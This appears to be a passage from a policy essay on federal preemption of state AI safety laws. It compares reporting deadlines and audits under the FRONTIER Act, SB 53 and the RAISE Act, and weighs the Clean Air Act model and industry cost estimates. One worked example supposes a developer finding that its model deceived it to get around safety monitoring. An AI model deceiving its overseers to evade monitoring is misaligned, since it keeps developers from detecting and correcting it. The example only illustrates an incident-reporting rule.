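Even the enforcement role depends on a federal office that the bill barely establishes. The under secretary would pass many reports on to the states and would also have to write the rules that attorneys general enforced. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post. The July bill creates the under secretary in a one-sentence definition and provides no comparable budget. Its only fees would cover the cost of registering large developers.

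### An easy comparison: reporting deadlines

Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether a state law is stronger or weaker than the federal one. Reporting deadlines look like the simplest case. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, allows 15 days to report most critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Suppose the federal deadline were seven days, and a developer discovered on Monday, March 1, 2027, that its model had been deceiving it to get around safety monitoring, an incident that all three laws cover.

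| State | State deadline | First report due under a federal ceiling | First report due under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | March 8 | March 4 |
| California | 15 days | March 8 | March 8 |
| A state with no rule | None | March 8 | March 8 |

Whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling affects only New York's date, because the federal rule overrides California's 15-day rule either way.

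California's SB 53 shortens its 15-day reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the seven-day federal law had no such exception, it would be stricter than California's ordinary rule but weaker than its 24-hour rule. A sensible floor would remove the 15-day rule and keep the 24-hour one, which requires comparing the laws provision by provision.

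The July bill sets the federal reporting deadline at 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risks. New York's general deadline would match the federal one. It is unclear whether a floor that protects only "more protective" state laws would preserve one that is equally protective. If not, New York would lose its own right to the report and would have to rely on its attorney general opting in to the federal system.

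Displacing a weaker state law also has a limited effect. A developer that reports to the federal government on day three does not break California's 15-day rule, and the state rule does not excuse it from the federal deadline. Displacing California's rule only spares the developer a second report to a second agency. The "more protective" test therefore separates state duties that duplicate federal ones from those that add to them.

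### A harder comparison: audits

Audits are harder to rank than deadlines because they can differ in frequency and scope. The FRONTIER Act contains two kinds: a yearly audit that checks whether large developers have followed their own safety frameworks, and an assessment of whether very large developers' frameworks and other safeguards are good enough.

Suppose Congress required only the broader assessment, every two years, and a state required the narrower compliance audit every three months. Which law protects people more depends on what goes wrong:

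- A developer's framework contains no test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The developer follows the framework faithfully, so it could pass eight state audits in two years. The broader federal assessment is much more likely to find the missing test.
- The framework is sound, but the developer stops running its tests a month after a federal assessment. A state audit should find this within about three months. The next federal assessment is almost two years away.

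Neither law is simply stricter, because complying with either one does not guarantee compliance with the other. A three-day deadline, by contrast, is stricter than a seven-day one because any company that meets the first also meets the second.

Congress could avoid ranking the two kinds of audit by preserving any state requirement that federal law does not also impose. The state's quarterly audits would then survive, and the developer would have to undergo both kinds. Judges could apply this test fairly easily, but it would preserve almost every state duty that was not an exact copy of a federal one. If Congress instead told courts to compare the laws as a whole, a judge would have to decide whether frequency or breadth reduces risk more. The state could then lose a useful check because the federal law seemed better overall.

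Disclosure rules are also difficult because a stricter rule may not be safer. The July bill lets developers black out parts of their public reports to protect cybersecurity or national security. A state that required full publication would give the public more information but might also help attackers.

### Who would decide

The July bill lets the under secretary write rules on several subjects, but not on the relationship between federal and state law. Unless the new text changes this, judges will decide which state laws are more protective, probably when a developer sues to block a state law or a state tries to enforce one. Courts could disagree about similar laws until the Supreme Court settled the matter. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have had to interpret federal statutes themselves rather than simply defer to an agency's reading, so an opinion from the Commerce Department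 would not bind them.

Congress could expressly give the decision to the department. Officials there would know more about AI audits than most judges, but a new administration could reverse their decisions, as happened with California's car waiver. Congress could instead borrow from the waiver process and let each state determine that its law is at least as protective as the federal one, with courts overturning only arbitrary determinations. That would favour the states and leave developers less certain about which laws they could successfully challenge.

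Congress could also reduce disputes by specifying in the statute that a shorter reporting deadline is always more protective, and that states may add audits but not replace federal ones. These rules would settle the deadline and audit examples above. Similar rules for disclosure would be harder to write because Congress would first have to decide how much information developers should keep from the public.

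## Whether the model suits AI

The Clean Air Act's model suits AI only if five conditions hold. States must learn something useful by trying different rules, and each state must be able to regulate AI within its borders without setting the rules for other states. State agencies need the skills and staff to implement the rules. The benefits must outweigh the burden of rules that differ from state to state, and the federal government must set a meaningful floor and keep it up to date.

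### Learning from different rules

State laws on political deepfakes (AI-generated images or recordings of politicians doing things they never did) show how states can learn. Congress considered several bills before the 2024 elections and passed none, while at least 20 states enacted laws. Rubenstein describes how these laws differ. Texas's covers the 30 days before an election, while Colorado's covers the 60 days before a primary and the 90 days before a general election. Some states impose criminal penalties and others civil liability.

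Such differences let researchers measure what a law does. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) looks at how candidates' use of AI-generated content changed after their state's law took effect, and compares that change with what candidates did elsewhere in the same election years. That comparison would be impossible if every state had adopted the same rule on the same day. A federal floor could help states pool what they learn. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) argues that common baselines for documentation and incident reporting would do this while leaving room for stronger local protections.

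Opponents reply that AI experiments do not stay in one state. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025) that states stop being laboratories when one or two large ones set rules that companies must follow nationwide. The policy analyst Neil Chilson similarly says in Nicastro (2025), *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, that a state's policy is no longer an experiment once its effects spread beyond the state.

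Rubenstein answers that these spillovers can force workable compromises. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of past technologies, offers some support for this. Carmakers opposed California's first emission limits in the 1960s, then asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own. But the compromise can be weak. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a bill that banned such state laws and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard.

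Colorado is the best recent test of Thierer's prediction for AI. Its 2024 law covered AI systems used in "consequential" decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. It would have required reasonable care from developers and deployers to prevent discrimination, along with documentation and impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and later asked Congress to preempt laws like it. Legislators delayed the law to June 30, 2026, and on May 14 Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled.

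The strictest state's rules did not end up governing everyone. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Texas narrowed one before passing it, and Colorado scaled back its own law without an act of Congress. But Colorado replaced that law before companies had to comply, so it never found out whether impact assessments reduce discrimination or what they cost. It is also unclear how much the state acted on what it had learned and how much it gave way to lawsuits and lobbying. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, does not see the rewrite as a correction and says the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

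A federal floor would also limit what states could learn, because they could experiment only with stricter rules. If the federal reporting deadline were too short, no state could show this by trying a longer one.

### A power plant or a car?

AI developers look more like carmakers than power plants. A power plant stands in one state, where state inspectors can visit it, while carmakers sell to a national market, which led Congress to allow only two sets of standards. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that a large model costs a great deal to develop and relatively little to provide to each extra customer, and that developers sell much the same product nationwide. Industries like this gain the most from uniform rules. But many uses of AI, such as evaluating mortgage applications, fall in areas where states have long made policy and know the local market.

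The car comparison fits some developer duties better than others. If California regulates how a company trains a model, the rule affects every copy, so it effectively applies in Texas too. A rule that chatbots must tell users they are not human is easier to confine to one state, since companies can usually estimate where a user is. A duty to send California a safety report does not change the product. If all fifty states required such reports, developers would have a lot of paperwork but could still offer the same model everywhere.

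Even so, Frazier argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that some state AI bills could deny a product to all Americans. Frazier contrasts them with a California law that bars shops from selling pork unless farmers raised the pigs under the state's rules. The Supreme Court allowed that law, which Frazier says did not force farmers in other states to change their whole production process.

Courts offer developers some protection against such laws. R Street Institute's *Congress should lead on AI policy, not the states* cites a 1981 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks. But Congress can authorise state burdens on interstate commerce that courts would otherwise reject, so a clearly worded federal floor might remove this protection.

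Deployment is not entirely local either. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes employers that build a hiring system from several vendors' products. One vendor might audit its résumé reader under New York City's rules, which require measuring how often the system selects people from different groups. Another might have documents for Colorado's original law, which required an impact assessment but did not specify a measure. The employer would have to combine the two, and no regulation explained how. A federal floor that defined a common test would help, even if states could add to it.

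Data centres are the part of AI most like power plants, because they stand in one place and use local electricity and water. David Beier, a former White House adviser, argues in *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review) that state utility commissions and environmental agencies have decades of experience with the problems data centres raise. He would leave data centres to the states and give the federal government the lead on national security and cybersecurity.

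The Clean Air Act also has a rule for harm that crosses state lines. Under its "good neighbor" provision, a state's plan must prohibit emissions that contribute significantly to another state's failure to meet an air quality standard. EPA uses computer models to estimate how much each state adds to ozone levels at downwind monitors. For the 2015 ozone standard, EPA looked more closely at states that added at least 0.7 parts per billion, or 1 per cent of the limit, and assessed what cuts they could make at reasonable cost.

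An AI system can also cause harm far from its developer. If a company in a state with no safety rules lets thieves steal a model that can plan cyberattacks, the victims may be anywhere. New York can regulate models that companies offer to New Yorkers, but that does little against a stolen model running on a criminal's own computers. A federal floor would apply to the developer before the theft. However, nobody can model AI risk and assign each state a share of it, as EPA does with ozone, so Congress would have to regulate developers directly.

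The good neighbor rule does nothing about Thierer's complaint, because it restrains states whose pollution spreads, not states whose rules do.

### Can states do the work?

Air quality has improved greatly under the Clean Air Act. According to EPA, combined emissions of six common pollutants fell by 78 per cent between 1970 and 2020. Federal car standards account for part of the drop, so the figure does not measure how well state agencies implemented the Act.

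Direct evidence on the agencies is mixed at best. In 2011 EPA's inspector general found that state enforcement of environmental laws often missed national goals and varied widely between states, and that EPA did not consistently hold weak states to its standards. States were also slow to issue the operating permits that Congress created in 1990. They should have finished the first round in the late 1990s but had issued only about 70 per cent by the end of 2001. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, reported in 2019 that 40 states had cut about 4,400 jobs in all at their environmental agencies over the previous decade, though those agencies handle water and waste as well as air.

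States would start with less expertise on frontier AI than they had on air pollution. Thierer argues that state officials lack the technical knowledge and classified intelligence needed to judge the risks of advanced models. Fu and Phillips-Robins agree that federal agencies will attract the right people much more easily than states will. They point to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates models for national security risks, though they think the US is still far from matching the UK's AI Security Institute.

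State legislators are also still working out basic questions. At a Washington panel on preemption on December 1, 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said that Utah lawmakers were considering whether to require AI audits, and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The lawmakers wanted to avoid expanding the state government. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, replied that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC and defends strong state laws, questioned whether federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI.

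Even if states hired the experts, there would be little reason for all of them to review frontier developers. The Clean Air Act relies on states partly because thousands of large plants need permits and inspections, but only a few companies build frontier models. If every state reviewed their safety plans, fifty agencies would compete for the same scarce specialists and largely repeat each other's work.

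Cooperative federalism is a much better fit for employers, insurers, landlords and hospitals that use AI. They are numerous and spread across the country, and state civil rights agencies, insurance commissioners and attorneys general already regulate them. A state insurance examiner needs some training to check an automated claims system, but can already recognize a wrongful denial.

### What differing rules cost

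The largest cost estimate comes from the technology industry. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

The smaller part of the estimate, $39 billion, comes from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener assumes that uniform rules would raise AI adoption among professional services contractors by 20 per cent. Since workers who use AI are about 15 per cent more productive, by CCIA's figures, this would raise productivity by 3 per cent. Applying that 3 per cent to $1.3 trillion of contracts over ten years gives $39 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but no evidence supports the 20 per cent figure.

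The other $561 billion is added tax revenue, and the method fails here. Wagener uses a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. That is about $660 billion a year by then, of which the government would collect 17.3 per cent in taxes. But the projection covers the whole effect of generative AI, and Wagener credits all of it to preemption, which implies that AI would add nothing to GDP for a decade unless Congress displaced state laws.

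This is implausible given estimates of AI's total effect on the budget. Penn Wharton's own estimate, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, is that generative AI could cut federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026) combines Penn Wharton's projections with the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb and gets about $435 billion. These figures are not directly comparable with Wagener's, because deficits also depend on spending, but both are smaller than the benefit he claims for preemption alone.

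AI could add more to federal revenue than CCIA estimates. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a rapid-growth scenario from Yale researchers in which AI adds $216 billion in 2030, compared with $47 billion in CCIA's table for that year. The problem with CCIA's estimate is that it does not measure how much revenue state laws take away, not that it overstates AI's contribution.

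A consistent estimate would use the 20 per cent assumption throughout. If adoption were 20 per cent higher with preemption, and GDP gains rose in proportion, preemption would account for one-sixth of the total gain, or about $94 billion of the $561 billion. Even that figure would be too high for a federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

Wagener's earlier estimate has the same weakness. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published six months before, put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The later total is more than double that, mainly because Wagener used a different projection of AI-driven growth, not because he had new evidence about state laws.

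Other figures give little indication of how much the differences between rules add to costs. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Fortune, 2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17 per cent to the cost of AI systems. A single federal law would also create compliance costs, so preemption would not save the full amount. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that 65 per cent of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws, but this figure measures concern rather than expense. The App Association, a trade group, concedes that the "full economic impact remains uncertain", according to S&P Global.

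State rules still impose real costs. At the December panel, Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect or keep to do it. He warned that small businesses might leave some states. But without measures of the extra cost and of the harm that state rules prevent, nobody can say whether state AI laws as a whole are worth having. It makes more sense to assess particular duties, because their burdens differ. A second incident report costs a frontier developer little, while two incompatible bias tests could force a small vendor to leave a market.

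### Keeping the floor high and current

Congress could set a floor so low that it changes almost nothing. Butler told the panel that Congress should find the strongest protections that states have adopted and match them in federal law, leaving direct conflicts to ordinary preemption. This would make the rules more uniform, since states would have less reason to add their own. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal and that the question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". He probably has a different kind of uniformity in mind, since a strong floor would bind his members in every state. A weak floor would leave most of today's patchwork in place.

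Fiefia would divide AI regulation by subject, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states keeping authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online. He also attacked a three-year ban on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The ban comes from the June discussion draft, not from the FRONTIER Act, where Keith places it. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers had opposed it in a letter that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

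Fiefia's worry about speed applies to federal standards too. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required EPA to review its air quality standards every five years, but the agency left its 1978 limit on lead unchanged until 2008, when it cut the limit to a tenth of the old level. An AI rule that fell three years behind might miss several generations of models. The risk of such delays is the best argument for a federal floor over a ceiling, because states could act while the federal government waited.

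States can also resist a federal programme that they help to run. In 2010 Texas refused to issue the greenhouse gas permits that EPA required for large new plants. EPA issued them itself, so companies had to deal with both governments until the state legislature voted in 2013 to take the job back. The legal scholars Jessica Bulman-Pozen and Heather Gerken call this "uncooperative federalism" and argue that it can be useful because the officials who run a programme are well placed to challenge it. But a state that wanted to attract AI companies could resist more quietly, by accepting poor safety plans and never inspecting the companies, and the backstop could not help until federal officials noticed.

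They may also prefer not to step in. Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state AI office within 15 days. It passed a Utah House committee without dissent, but on February 12, 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Fiefia has since won a seat there and plans to try again. A federal floor could protect such a law in court, but it would not stop an administration from pressing state legislators to reject it or from failing to enforce the floor.
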